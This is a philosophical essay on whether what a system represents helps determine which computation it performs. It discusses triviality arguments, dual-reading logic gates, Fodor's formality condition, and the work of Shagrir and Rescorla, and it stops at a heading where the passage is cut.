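# Does What a System Computes Depend on What It Represents?

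## What it means to ask which computation a system performs

Philosophers of computing and of cognitive science ask how to individuate computations, that is, what makes a physical process the particular computation it is. For example, when a chip adds two numbers, some other mathematical description may fit the same voltages just as well, so they ask what makes the chip's activity addition.

States of computers, and perhaps of brains, often stand for something, such as a bank balance or the edge of a table. The main disagreement is over whether what they stand for helps determine which computation the system performs. On the semantic view of computation, it does. Shagrir puts the claim strongly in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, saying that specific content "determines what mathematical function the system computes". Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account, thinks that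 the functions and organisation of a system's parts are enough to determine the computation. Frances Egan accepts that the states have a thin mathematical content, but treats all other talk of their meaning as commentary on the theory.

### Abstract and physical computation

Mathematicians study computation without reference to any physical machine. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each defined what it means for a step-by-step procedure to compute a function. Turing used an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions.

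A function, in this sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and several algorithms can compute the same function. Rescorla's example in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method divides one number by the other, then repeats the step with the divisor and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6, the last remainder before 0. A slower procedure tries 18, 17, 16 and so on until a number divides both, and it reaches 6 on the thirteenth try. Someone who asks which computation a machine performs may therefore mean either the function or the algorithm.

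Functions, algorithms and Turing machines are abstract, so they have no location and no physical effects. A physical system, such as a laptop, implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains implementation with a two-level diagram. On the upper level, an abstract machine passes from state s1 to state s2. On the lower level, a physical system passes from state p1 to state p2. A mapping pairs p1 with s1 and p2 with s2, so that the physical changes mirror the abstract ones.

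Rescorla uses a lift as a toy example. The abstract model has four states (door open or closed, first floor or second) and four buttons, with a table that gives the next state for each combination. If the door is closed on the first floor and someone presses "up", the next state is "door closed, second floor". A real lift implements the model if it would behave as the table specifies, whichever state it was in and whichever button a passenger pressed. Rescorla thinks implementation requires little more than that the model describe the system accurately. He doubts that anyone will reduce the notion of implementation to simpler ones.

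### Why a bare mapping is too cheap

The lift is an easy case because its model is described in terms of doors and floors. Most computational models don't refer to anything physical. Their states are just "A" and "B", or 0 and 1, so a theorist has to supply the mapping. The simple mapping account, an early and very liberal theory, requires only that some mapping exist under which the physical changes mirror the abstract ones, but such mappings are easy to make up.

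Hilary Putnam gave the best-known proof of this in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) goes through it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The proof concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. For example, we can map a rock's states between 12:00 and 12:07 onto an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam argues that the rock's complete physical state is never the same twice, because outside radiation keeps disturbing it. We divide the seven minutes into seven intervals and call the rock's condition during them s1 to s7. We then define physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", so the rock has gone through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock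 has implemented the automaton.

The recipe works for any rock and any automaton that takes no inputs, because one can group the rock's successive conditions to match whatever sequence the automaton's rules produce. If having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, as many in cognitive science have believed, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the foundation of a theory of mind.

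Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He told his audience that the wall behind him was implementing Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall, he argued, would implement any program, including any that a brain implements.

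Chalmers's reply to Putnam relies on an automaton's table being a set of conditionals, such as "if the machine is in A, it goes to B." Putnam's rock satisfies these only in the weak sense that b did follow a during those seven minutes. Chalmers wants the conditional to hold as a causal regularity, meaning that the system would have gone from a to b however it had come to be in a, and even in somewhat different surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. Its successive temperatures can be labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, which is what a NOT gate yields when it feeds its output back to itself. But in the evening, without the sun to warm it, the rock may well cool down from the same starting temperature.

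A stricter requirement covers rules that a given run never uses. Suppose an automaton has a rule that leads from state C to state D. To implement the automaton, a system must have physical states that correspond to C and that would lead to D if the system entered them, even if it never does. Putnam's construction does not meet this requirement, because it reproduces only the sequence of states in a single run, and an automaton is defined by its whole table of rules.

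Chalmers then raises a problem for his own reply. If the rock has a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever it is set, then for any automaton without inputs, one can construct a mapping that satisfies all of these conditionals. Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it implements the second by the definition so far.

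Chalmers's remedy is to use what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Each of its states is a list of components, and a rule gives the next value of each component from the present values of all the components and the input. A physical system implements such an automaton only if a separate region of the system corresponds to each component, and only if the system would change correctly from every combination of values. Very few systems have that much causal structure, and a rock has nothing like it. In principle, a system could still meet these conditions trivially if every component stored the entire previous state of all the components. But a three-component system of that kind would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude even these systems, but he admits that he has not found a condition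 that does so. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its stored values from place to place.

These unresolved details do not revive the claim that a wall runs a word processor. Searle himself thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block that claim. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, and that a voltage becomes a 0 or a 1 because somebody treats it as one. Chalmers answers that once the conditions for implementing an automaton are specified, whether a system meets them is an objective matter. That seems right about walls, but it is less clear that it answers Searle's objection when a system meets the conditions for two different computations at once.

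### Whether a thing computes, and which computation it performs

Kersten's (2026) review of Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* begins with the puzzle of why phones and brains should count as computing systems when rocks and buckets of water do not. This puzzle is about whether a thing computes at all. Even when everyone agrees that a device computes, we can still ask which computation it performs.

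The literature often conflates the question of whether a system computes at all with the question of which computation it performs. Triviality arguments encourage this because they threaten the answers to both. If a wall implements every program, then everything is a computer and no computer runs one program in particular. But a theory can answer one question and leave the other open. Someone might think that a system computes only if its states represent something, but that the form of the processing alone determines which computation it performs. Someone else might think that a mechanism can compute without representing anything, but that when its states do have meanings, those meanings help us choose between rival descriptions. Triviality arguments about rocks and buckets don't decide between these two views.

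Chalmers's causal conditions mostly serve to block the conclusion that a rock implements every computation. They do not assign each system a single computation, as he acknowledges. Every system implements a trivial automaton with one state. A computer can run several programs at the same time, and a brain presumably implements many automata, depending on which part of it one considers and in how much detail. These descriptions pick out different parts of the system, or the same parts at different levels of detail, so nobody has to choose between them, but other cases are harder.

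### One gate, two computations

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electrical gate, G, with two input wires and one output wire. G responds to two voltage ranges, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. This is a complete description of G's physical behavior at the precision of an ordinary laboratory voltmeter.

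To read voltages as logical values, someone has to decide which voltage range counts as True. The first three columns of the table give G's physical behaviour, and the last two give each row's logical translation under the two possible choices.

| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) | High is True, low is False | Low is True, high is False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | False, False → False | True, True → True |
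| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | False, True → False | True, False → True |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | True, False → False | False, True → True |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | True, True → True | False, False → False |

In the fourth column, G computes AND, because the output is True only when both inputs are. In the fifth, it computes inclusive OR, because the output is True when at least one input is. These functions differ when one input is True and the other False, yet the gate itself is the same in both columns. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

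Fresco and colleagues have terms for the two stages. A grounding function lists a system's physical inputs with the corresponding physical outputs, as the first three columns do. A labelling replaces the physical quantities with labels such as 0 and 1, giving each quantity the same label on every wire. Without that consistency, one could read high as True on the input wires and as False on the output wire, and G would also be a NAND gate. Fresco and colleagues call a system multiply specifiable if its grounding function has two labellings that use the same labels but are not logically equivalent, and they conclude that what such a system computes is indeterminate.

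This case is very different from Putnam's rock. A proposed grounding function is a scientific hypothesis about the system, which measurements can refute, so a theorist cannot make one up to suit the desired answer. The theorist can choose only the labelling, and a gate with two ranges allows two labellings. Requiring causal and counterfactual structure does not help to choose between them. Under both AND and OR, every row of the table is a reliable regularity that holds for inputs nobody has yet applied, and each input has its own wire. Both descriptions also cover the whole gate at the same level of detail, so we cannot say that they describe different things.

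Some functions stay the same when the labels are swapped. A NOT gate's output is low when its input is high and high when its input is low, so it is a NOT gate under either labelling. Logicians call such functions self-dual. A circuit made only of parts that compute self-dual functions also computes a self-dual function, so swapping the labels does not change which function it computes. But self-dual functions are the exception. Exclusive OR, for example, which is True when exactly one input is True, becomes logical equivalence under the swap.

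Fresco and colleagues argue that saying G computes "AND or OR" still predicts what the gate does but is less informative than either description alone, and that an investigator should not stop there. They do not regard the indeterminacy as a defect that a theory of computation must remove. Many others do, and they look to the meaning of G's states, or to its physical or functional properties, for a further fact that makes it an AND gate or an OR gate. Besides the choice of labels, the choice of how to sort physical states into types also creates indeterminacy. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) discusses this problem, which becomes pressing for a device with three voltage ranges instead of two.

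### Vehicles and their contents

To ask whether meaning could be the further fact, we need to distinguish a physical state from what it means. Suppose an engineer puts G into a two-door car, with a sensor on each door that sends a high voltage when the door is shut. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that the system processes, considered apart from any meaning. In this case, it is the voltage on the wire. The content is what the state is about, such as the left door being shut. A state with content can be wrong. If the sensor sticks, the wire carries 1.2 volts while the door is open, and the state misrepresents the door even though nothing is wrong with it as a voltage.

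Content about doors is distal content, meaning content about things in the world. Egan calls it cognitive content and contrasts it with mathematical content, which consists of the arguments and values of a mathematical function to which a theorist maps the system's states. If high is read as True, the mathematical content of the 1.2 volts is the value True, or 1, as an argument of the function AND. The two kinds of content can vary separately. If someone moves the gate from the car to a greenhouse and connects it to the vents, its states are now about vents, but the voltages stay the same, and so does the mathematical content as long as the labels don't change.

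The car also shows that a defender of the semantic view has to say more than that content settles which computation the gate performs. Suppose everyone agrees that high means "shut" and low means "open". The output of G is high exactly when both doors are shut, which sounds like AND, and low exactly when at least one door is open, which sounds like OR. Both statements are true of the same gate with the same distal contents. The defender must therefore specify which contents count and how they make one of the two voltages the True one.

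### Brains and trained networks

One can usually find out what a manufactured chip computes by asking the designer or reading the data sheet, but brains have no data sheet. If recordings suggest that a group of neurons computes a function f, Fresco and colleagues warn that it is hasty to explain the animal's behaviour that way, because the same neurons may equally well compute another function g. The neuroscientist has to find something else, perhaps in the neighbouring structures, that favours f. Engineers can read every number inside a trained neural network, but they did not write the algorithm it runs, because training adjusted the numbers until the outputs were good enough. Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model has to predict, under a stated mapping, what happens when they intervene on the network. Chalmers also required a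 mapping and a set of counterfactuals, and gate G meets that standard for two different functions.

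## Fodor's "no computation without representation"

The slogan "no computation without representation" comes from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a system has to represent something in order to compute. But he thought the form of its symbols, not what they represent, determines which computation it performs. His position is therefore weaker than the semantic view, though the slogan is easy to mistake for a statement of that view.

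### The argument from psychology

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose sentences are physical states of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the argument as abductive, meaning that Fodor inferred the language's existence from the success of the psychological theories that assume it.

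Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought: No Syntax Without Semantics*, has an example that helps to lay the argument out. Alf believes that eggs are poisonous, believes that the thing in front of him is an egg, and wants not to eat poisonous things. Together these states cause him to form the intention not to eat it. From here Fodor's reasoning takes four steps:

1. Psychologists explain behaviour by citing inferences and choices. Alf leaves the egg because he concludes that it is poisonous and chooses not to eat it.
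2. Inferences and choices depend on what mental states are about. Alf's two beliefs lead to his intention because both concern eggs. If he had taken the thing for a potato, he might have eaten it.
3. These states also have to cause one another physically, and computation is the only known mechanism that keeps physical causes in step with content. A machine can follow the rule "given *if p then q* and *p*, write *q*" by checking only the forms of the sentences. If the sentences it starts with are true, the one it writes will be true as well.
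4. So thinking is probably computation, and the states that take part in it are the ones that have contents. In other words, they are representations.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists Fodor's argument under the heading "The Only Game in Town", and an argument of that kind is weaker if there is a rival theory. Crane notes that supporters of connectionism, who model the mind as a network of simple units, may deny that cognitive science needs Fodor's account.

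Even if all four steps succeed, the conclusion is only about minds, because the argument begins with the explanation of behaviour. It cannot show that a pocket calculator must represent anything to compute. Fodor gets the general claim, that all computation requires representation, from a definition. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) he writes that computational processes are "both symbolic and formal". They are symbolic because they operate on representations, and formal because they do so in virtue of, roughly, the representations' syntax. If "computational" means this, a process without representations is not a computation. Someone who rejects the definition, as Piccinini does, will want an independent reason to accept it.

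The slogan does not appear in that paper, although philosophers cite the paper for it. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir cites page 37 of *The Language of Thought* for the wording, page 31 for the variant "no representations, no computations", page 62 of a 1984 book by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, and page 122 of the 1980 paper. But the 1980 paper is on pages 63 to 73 of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and pages 307 to 338 of Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design*, so the page number probably belongs to another work. Some writers cite the slogan as "Fodor 1981", also with page 122, which falls within Fodor's 1981 article *The mind-body problem* (*Scientific American*, pages 114 to 125).

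### The formality condition

Fodor calls the formal half of his definition the formality condition. Under this condition, mental processes have access only to the non-semantic properties of representations, and not to their truth, reference or meaning. Fodor admits that he cannot say exactly what formality is, because nobody has a complete list of semantic properties. Instead, he says metaphorically that formal operations respond to the "shapes" of symbols. Such a shape may be the outline of a letter, a voltage or an electrochemical state of the brain.

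Fodor illustrates the condition with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, which discussed toy blocks in something like English and appeared to rearrange them on request. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Everything the program "believed" was therefore false, but this did not affect how it ran.

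A process that responds only to the shapes of symbols can still track differences in content, provided that symbols that differ in content also differ in shape. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus, yet a person can believe something about one without believing it about the other. Fodor explains this by supposing that the two beliefs involve symbols of different shapes, which can have different effects. Similarly, Jocasta is Oedipus's mother, but he courts her when he thinks of her as "Jocasta", and the tragedy follows when he thinks of her as "my mother".

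Fodor also sketches a reason to think that no mental process could break the formality condition. The rules "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and "if you believe it is raining, take an umbrella" can require different actions. Someone who wrongly believes that it is raining obeys the rule about belief by taking an umbrella, and the rule about rain by leaving it at home. But nobody can try to follow the two rules in different ways, because once people have done all they can to check that the belief is justified, they have no further way to check that it is true. This seems right about rules that people try to follow, but it gives less support to the condition as a claim about brain processes, most of which nobody carries out on purpose.

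### Representation makes a computer, and syntax sorts computations

Fodor gives examples of people whose thoughts have the same form but different contents. When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", Sam's thought is about Sam and Misha's is about Misha, so one may be true and the other false. In another example, which Fodor borrows from Putnam, everyone in Boston has an exact physical duplicate on a distant planet, but what the duplicates call "water" has the chemical structure XYZ instead of H2O. Putnam concludes that the duplicates never think about water. Under a theory that obeys the formality condition, they are still in the same mental states as the Bostonians, because their mental representations have the same shapes. Fodor thinks psychology needs to classify mental states by form, since this explains why Sam and Misha behave alike.

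Shagrir finds the same division between the roles of representation and syntax in Fodor's books. In *The Language of Thought*, representation separates computers from things that do not compute. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), syntax separates one kind of computation from another, and a theorist can identify the syntax without identifying the meaning. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) groups Pylyshyn with Fodor on the first point, because both require a computer to have a certain architecture and to operate on things that have semantic properties. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) report that Fodor came to treat a representation's syntactic properties as essential to it and non-relational, which means that they do not depend on anything outside it. Whether a thought is about H2O or XYZ, however, depends partly on something outside the thought.

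Shagrir, who defends the stronger claim that content also helps to sort computations, leaves open whether Fodor's combination is consistent. The combination is not obviously contradictory. For comparison, a metal disc has to come from an official mint to be a coin, but a machine can sort coins by diameter and weight alone.

The combination does not settle whether gate G computes AND or OR. On Fodor's view, G computes only if its states represent something, and connecting it to a car's doors would presumably make them do so. But the "shapes" of those states are just voltages, which fit AND and OR equally well, and Fodor does not let us use content to choose between them.

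What counts as representing is a harder problem for Fodor. He describes a machine that prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28" when someone types in a question about baseball pitchers, but he denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. If the programmer chooses to read the printout as a statement about Roberts, Fodor writes, "it's no business of the machine's." Yet the machine is plainly a computer. If the programmer's reading is enough to make its states representations, then whether the machine computes depends on how somebody treats it, which was Searle's complaint about computation in general. If the reading is not enough, Fodor's definition seems to exclude an ordinary computer. Fodor's 1980 paper doesn't answer this, because it is mainly about what psychologists can study.

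### Stich keeps the syntax and drops the content

If mental processes respond only to shape, psychologists may not need to mention content at all. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that they should not. He agreed with Fodor that there are sentences in the head, but thought a science of the mind should treat them as uninterpreted strings. He objected that we judge whether two people believe the same thing by loose standards of similarity that shift with context, and that strict scientific laws cannot rest on such judgments.

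As Crane describes Stich's "syntactic theory of the mind", the theorist specifies a class of abstract formulas, maps the brain states that cause behaviour onto them, and uses formal relations among the formulas to state which brain states cause which. Suppose Alf now thinks that eggs are wholesome, and eats one. In Stich's terms, he is in two "B-states", whose formulas correspond roughly to "eggs are wholesome" and "this is an egg", and a "D-state", whose formula corresponds to "I shall eat wholesome things". B-states replace beliefs and D-states replace desires. The formulas have no meaning, and the English sentences are only there to help the reader. If this theory is coherent, a mind could process sentences without representing anything, and Fodor's slogan would be false of the case he designed it for.

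Crane argues that Stich's view is incoherent. Most of a brain state's non-semantic properties, such as its chemical composition, are not syntactic either, so a theorist needs a way to pick out the syntactic ones. Fodor can say that they are the properties through which a symbol plays its part in inference and intentional action. Stich cannot give that answer, because it relies on content.

Stich could instead look for the states that produce the behaviour we ordinarily explain by beliefs and desires. But then he has to say when two pieces of behaviour are the same. A man may greet a friend by waving, saying "hi" or punching him playfully on the arm, and these movements need not have much in common physically. According to Crane, who follows Pylyshyn and Fodor, they are alike because they are caused by states with some of the same contents.

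Alternatively, Stich could ignore everyday psychology and count as syntactic whatever the rules of his theory treat as syntactic. Crane objects with the example of trains in the south-east of England, which consist of engines and carriages. These combine according to a rule (an engine and at least one carriage, in any order), and a timetable governs how the trains interact. By the proposed standard, the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is a syntactic object. Crane finds this absurd and concludes that without semantics nobody can tell syntactic structure from any other causal structure.

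The argument about greetings is weaker, because Stich can reply that a mature psychology would stop grouping those actions together, though he admitted that a suitable vocabulary for behaviour might not exist yet. The railway argument is harder to answer, but it supports Fodor's slogan only if computation needs syntax in the linguist's sense. Chalmers's automata have a causal organisation that different physical systems can share, and his conditions for implementing them do not mention meaning. Crane accepts levels of description between the physical and the semantic, and denies only that having such a level is enough to give a system a syntax. Someone who thinks that causal organisation is enough for computation can agree with Crane about the word "syntax" and still reject the slogan.

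Crane concludes that if there is a language of thought, it has semantics as well as syntax, and he says this is "in a sense, another way of putting" Fodor's slogan. He also allows that we may be able to describe the syntax without mentioning the semantics, even though the language could not have one without the other. This fits Fodor's combination quite well. It does not imply that two systems with different contents must differ in syntax. Sam and Misha both have thoughts with content, so they meet Crane's requirement equally.

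### Laws about content, mechanisms without it

Crane does see a conflict between his conclusion and Fodor's 1980 paper, which ends by denying that truth and reference are psychological categories. Fodor's reason was practical. To state laws about how thoughts connect to things, a psychologist would need a scientific description of those things. Laws about thoughts of salt would have to wait for chemistry, and a general theory for all the other sciences. But if content has no place in psychology, it can hardly be what makes the brain's symbols syntactic. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, similarly asks whether the formality condition is compatible with psychological laws that refer to content.

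By 1987 Fodor had answered that a law and the mechanism behind it usually need different vocabularies. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but an account of the genetic mechanism does not mention tallness. Similarly, psychological laws can refer to what people believe and want, while the mechanisms that sustain the laws are computational. Crane welcomes this answer and points out that with it Fodor abandons the claim that semantic notions are not psychological.

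Fodor still had to explain why the mechanisms reliably conform to the laws. This became more pressing once he took content to be information, a relation between the brain and the world. According to Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, the central problem of *The Elm and the Expert* is whether computational processes can track content of this kind. Putnam's duplicates show the difficulty, since their symbol for "water" has the same shape whether it stands for H2O or XYZ.

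In 2008 Fodor still wrote that cognitive science is mostly about "intentional states as such". Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, interprets this as a claim about states that have their content essentially, so that a state with different content would be a different type of state. Fodor used content to individuate the states that figure in psychological laws and syntax to individuate the computations that implement those laws, which may be why he is so easy to mistake for a defender of the semantic view.

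## The case that content decides which computation is performed

Fodor used content to decide whether a system computes, and syntax to decide which computation it performs. Shagrir thinks content helps decide both. On the first question, he argues that the things we call computers carry information about something, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not. On the second, he gives what he calls the master argument, and credits Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla, among others, with versions of it. The argument starts from devices that carry out two computations at once.

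### A device with three voltage ranges

Shagrir's device P has two input wires and one output wire, and it responds to three voltage ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6 volts) and high (7 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. To treat P as a logic gate, we have to sort the three ranges into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. The table shows two ways to do this.

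| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Low and middle are 0, high is 1 | Low is 0, middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

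In the third column P computes AND, and in the fourth it computes inclusive OR. Grouping low and high together doesn't make P a logic gate, because two inputs from that group sometimes give an output in the same group (high and high give high) and sometimes give a middle output (high and low).

A second device, Q, has a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output if both are high. If low and middle are 0, Q computes exclusive OR. If only low is 0, it computes inclusive OR. Shagrir then combines P and Q in a simple adding machine that he takes from the philosopher Ned Block. Both devices receive the same two inputs. When low and middle are 0, the machine adds two binary digits, with P supplying the left-hand digit of the sum and Q the right-hand digit. Two high inputs make P's output high and Q's output middle, which we read as 10, the binary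 numeral for two. When only low is 0, we read the same two outputs as 11, and the machine is a pair of OR gates.

Two readings of a device can agree on which function it computes and still disagree about what it is doing at a given moment. A third device, R, outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. R computes AND whether we group the middle range with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are in the middle range, the same physical process takes 0 and 0 to 0 under the first grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 under the second.

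Such differences almost never cancel out in a larger circuit to make its functions under the two readings logically equivalent. According to Shagrir, Fresco and colleagues proved that the chance of this is close to nil once a system computes its function with five or more dual gates, which are gates with two readings, like P and Q.

Like gate G, P meets the causal conditions that Chalmers set. Shagrir claims that for any combinatorial-state automaton, someone could build a system that implements it and, at the same time, a different automaton with as many gates and as much memory. Such a system might be expensive and inefficient, but nothing in physics rules it out. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's, since Shagrir does not think that every system implements every automaton, or even that most systems implement two of similar complexity.

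### The master argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once, in the same physical properties.
2. When we classify the system by the computation it performs, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context, and the system's intrinsic properties cannot do it.
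4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

Shagrir concludes that content plays a part in the individuation of computations.

P and Q establish the first premise. For the second, Shagrir compares the adding machine with another that implements only the adder and not the pair of OR gates. When people use both machines to add, we want to say that they perform the same computation, despite the extra automaton in the first. If someone then uses the first machine for a job that depends on the pair of OR gates, the two machines no longer perform the same computation, although nothing inside either of them has changed. Similarly, we explain how the first machine adds by citing its AND and exclusive OR gates, and it doesn't help to mention that the machine also implements a pair of OR gates.

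Someone might accept this and still doubt that anything further has to select the automaton. A metal bar and a wooden bar can have the same temperature, and we don't need a further fact to select temperature from among their other properties. Shagrir replies that a classification by temperature has to group the two bars together, whereas a classification by computation need not group two machines together just because both implement the adder, since one of them may be working as a pair of OR gates. This reply depends on the second premise, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that P's real computation is the whole pattern over three ranges, with no need to choose between AND and OR. But if we do have to choose, P's voltages can't determine the choice, because both automata fit them equally well.

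To support the fourth premise, Shagrir supposes that P's low and middle voltages stand for the number zero and its high voltage for the number one, so that P computes AND. If instead low stands for zero, and middle and high both stand for one, P computes OR. The contents need not be numbers. Suppose a sensor implements two automata, and its low and middle outputs mean apples while its high output means oranges. The sensor then performs the computation of the automaton that treats low and middle alike. If we move it to a place where the middle output means oranges, it performs the other automaton's computation. Sometimes two automata group the inputs and outputs in the same way and differ only in whether they divide an internal state into two. Which computation is performed then depends on whether that state has one content throughout or a different content in each half.

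These examples show that content can select an automaton, but not that only content can. Piccinini thinks that the device's non-semantic relations to its surroundings are enough. The argument also doesn't apply to a system whose states have no content. Shagrir concedes that the master argument alone is compatible with a mixed view, on which content matters only in systems that have it. He relies on his simpler argument about stomachs and rocks to exclude computation without content. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, he says that the computational identity of devices whose internal states mean nothing is "truly" indeterminate.

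### Which states to group, and which group to call 1

With gate G, which has two voltage ranges, a theorist only has to choose which range to label True. With P, the theorist must first decide which ranges to treat as the same. We can call the problem with G indeterminacy of labelling and the added problem with P indeterminacy of grouping. Content resolves one of them better than the other.

Shagrir thinks that the computation depends on which states share a content, not on what the contents are. Suppose a sensor's low and middle outputs mean green and its high output means red. If we change the meanings to apple and orange, the grouping stays the same, and so does the computation. The computation changes only if the middle output comes to share its meaning with the high output instead of the low one. Shagrir's view falls between those of the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks that differences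 in visual content change the computation, and Egan, who thinks they never do.

Sameness and difference of content settle how to group the voltages, but not which group to call 1. Suppose P's low and middle voltages mean apples and its high voltage means oranges. P computes AND if oranges are 1 and OR if apples are 1. The car in which high meant "shut" and low meant "open" raised the same difficulty. Shagrir's example with the numbers zero and one avoids it because the contents are themselves the values of a logical function. In the fruit examples, his choice of one automaton over the other depends on his practice of writing 1 for the higher voltages.

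This makes P a weaker example than it looks. Each of its groupings gives AND under one labelling and OR under the other, so content that settled only the grouping would not determine which of the two P computes. Q is a better example. Under one grouping it computes exclusive OR or, with the labels swapped, logical equivalence. Under the other it computes inclusive OR or AND. No change of labels turns a function from one pair into a function from the other, so the grouping affects what Q computes whichever labels are used, and facts about sameness of content are enough to settle the grouping. The same is true of the adding machine.

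A defender of the semantic view could say that two labellings of one grouping are the same computation under two names. Shagrir comes close to this when he says a calculator would keep its computational identity if its digits 0 and 1 came to stand for an apple and an orange. But then G is no more an AND gate than an OR gate, whatever its states mean. To say that G is one rather than the other, the defender has to appeal to particular contents, such as truth values or numbers.

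### The same numerals in another base

Rescorla argues that particular contents do matter, using the example of a machine for Euclid's method from a computer science textbook by Harold Abelson and colleagues. The machine stores the current pair of numbers in two registers, *a* and *b*, and the remainder at each step in a third, *t*. Since the instructions are about numbers and their remainders, Rescorla holds that a physical machine can follow them only if its registers represent numbers.

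He then imagines two machines that are physically identical. One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base ten, the other to a society that uses base thirteen, where "20" means two thirteens, or 26. With "115" in *a* and "20" in *b*, each machine puts "15" in *t*. For the base-ten society this is correct, because 115 divided by 20 leaves a remainder of 15. For the base-thirteen society, the three numerals denote 187, 26 and 18, and 187 divided by 26 leaves a remainder of 5, not 18.

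Rescorla's example ends with this remainder, but the error carries through to the final answer. Both machines get "5" from "20" and "15", then "0" from "15" and "5", so they stop with "5" as the answer. This is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, but the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. The machines would also give the base-thirteen society a wrong answer if they started with "20" and "15", because they would again answer "5", while the greatest common divisor of 26 and 18 is 2.

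The two machines have exactly the same causal structure, yet only one of them finds greatest common divisors. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2013) concludes that causal structure isn't always enough to implement a computation. He says that a system's relations to its social environment, in this case to a society and its numerals, sometimes help determine whether it implements a computation.

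An obvious reply is that both machines perform the same operations on numerals, and that talk of numbers is just a convenient way to describe these operations. On this view, the instruction "add 1" should really be "replace each decimal numeral with the next one". Rescorla objects that these are different instructions. A machine can follow "add 1" in any notation, but the rewritten instruction applies only to decimal numerals, so computer scientists would have to revise many of their models. He is right that the instructions differ, and it would be odd to say that a binary machine and a decimal machine can't both run Euclid's method. But without revising these models, a critic can distinguish the computation on numerals, which both machines perform, from its use to find divisors, which succeeds for only one of them. Rescorla's example does not show that the use is part of the computation.

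Rescorla's argument also supports a different claim from Shagrir's. In either base, different numerals denote different numbers, ignoring leading zeros, so the pattern of sameness and difference is the same for both machines. By Shagrir's test, they therefore perform the same computation. Shagrir also thinks that implementing an automaton never depends on content, whereas Rescorla thinks it sometimes does.

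Rescorla, however, rejects the general semantic view. One of his counterexamples is a simple vending machine that accepts 5 or 10 cents and supplies a Coke, with change if necessary. It moves between internal states according to a table, and we can say that it follows the table without saying what those states mean. Shagrir agrees about the table but denies that the machine computes. He argues that an old vending machine emits cans and coins, and that if this were computing, any other physical process that follows a rule would be computing too. This is unlikely to persuade people who already call the vending machine a simple computer, so the dispute may be partly about how to use the word "compute".

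### What the view does not claim

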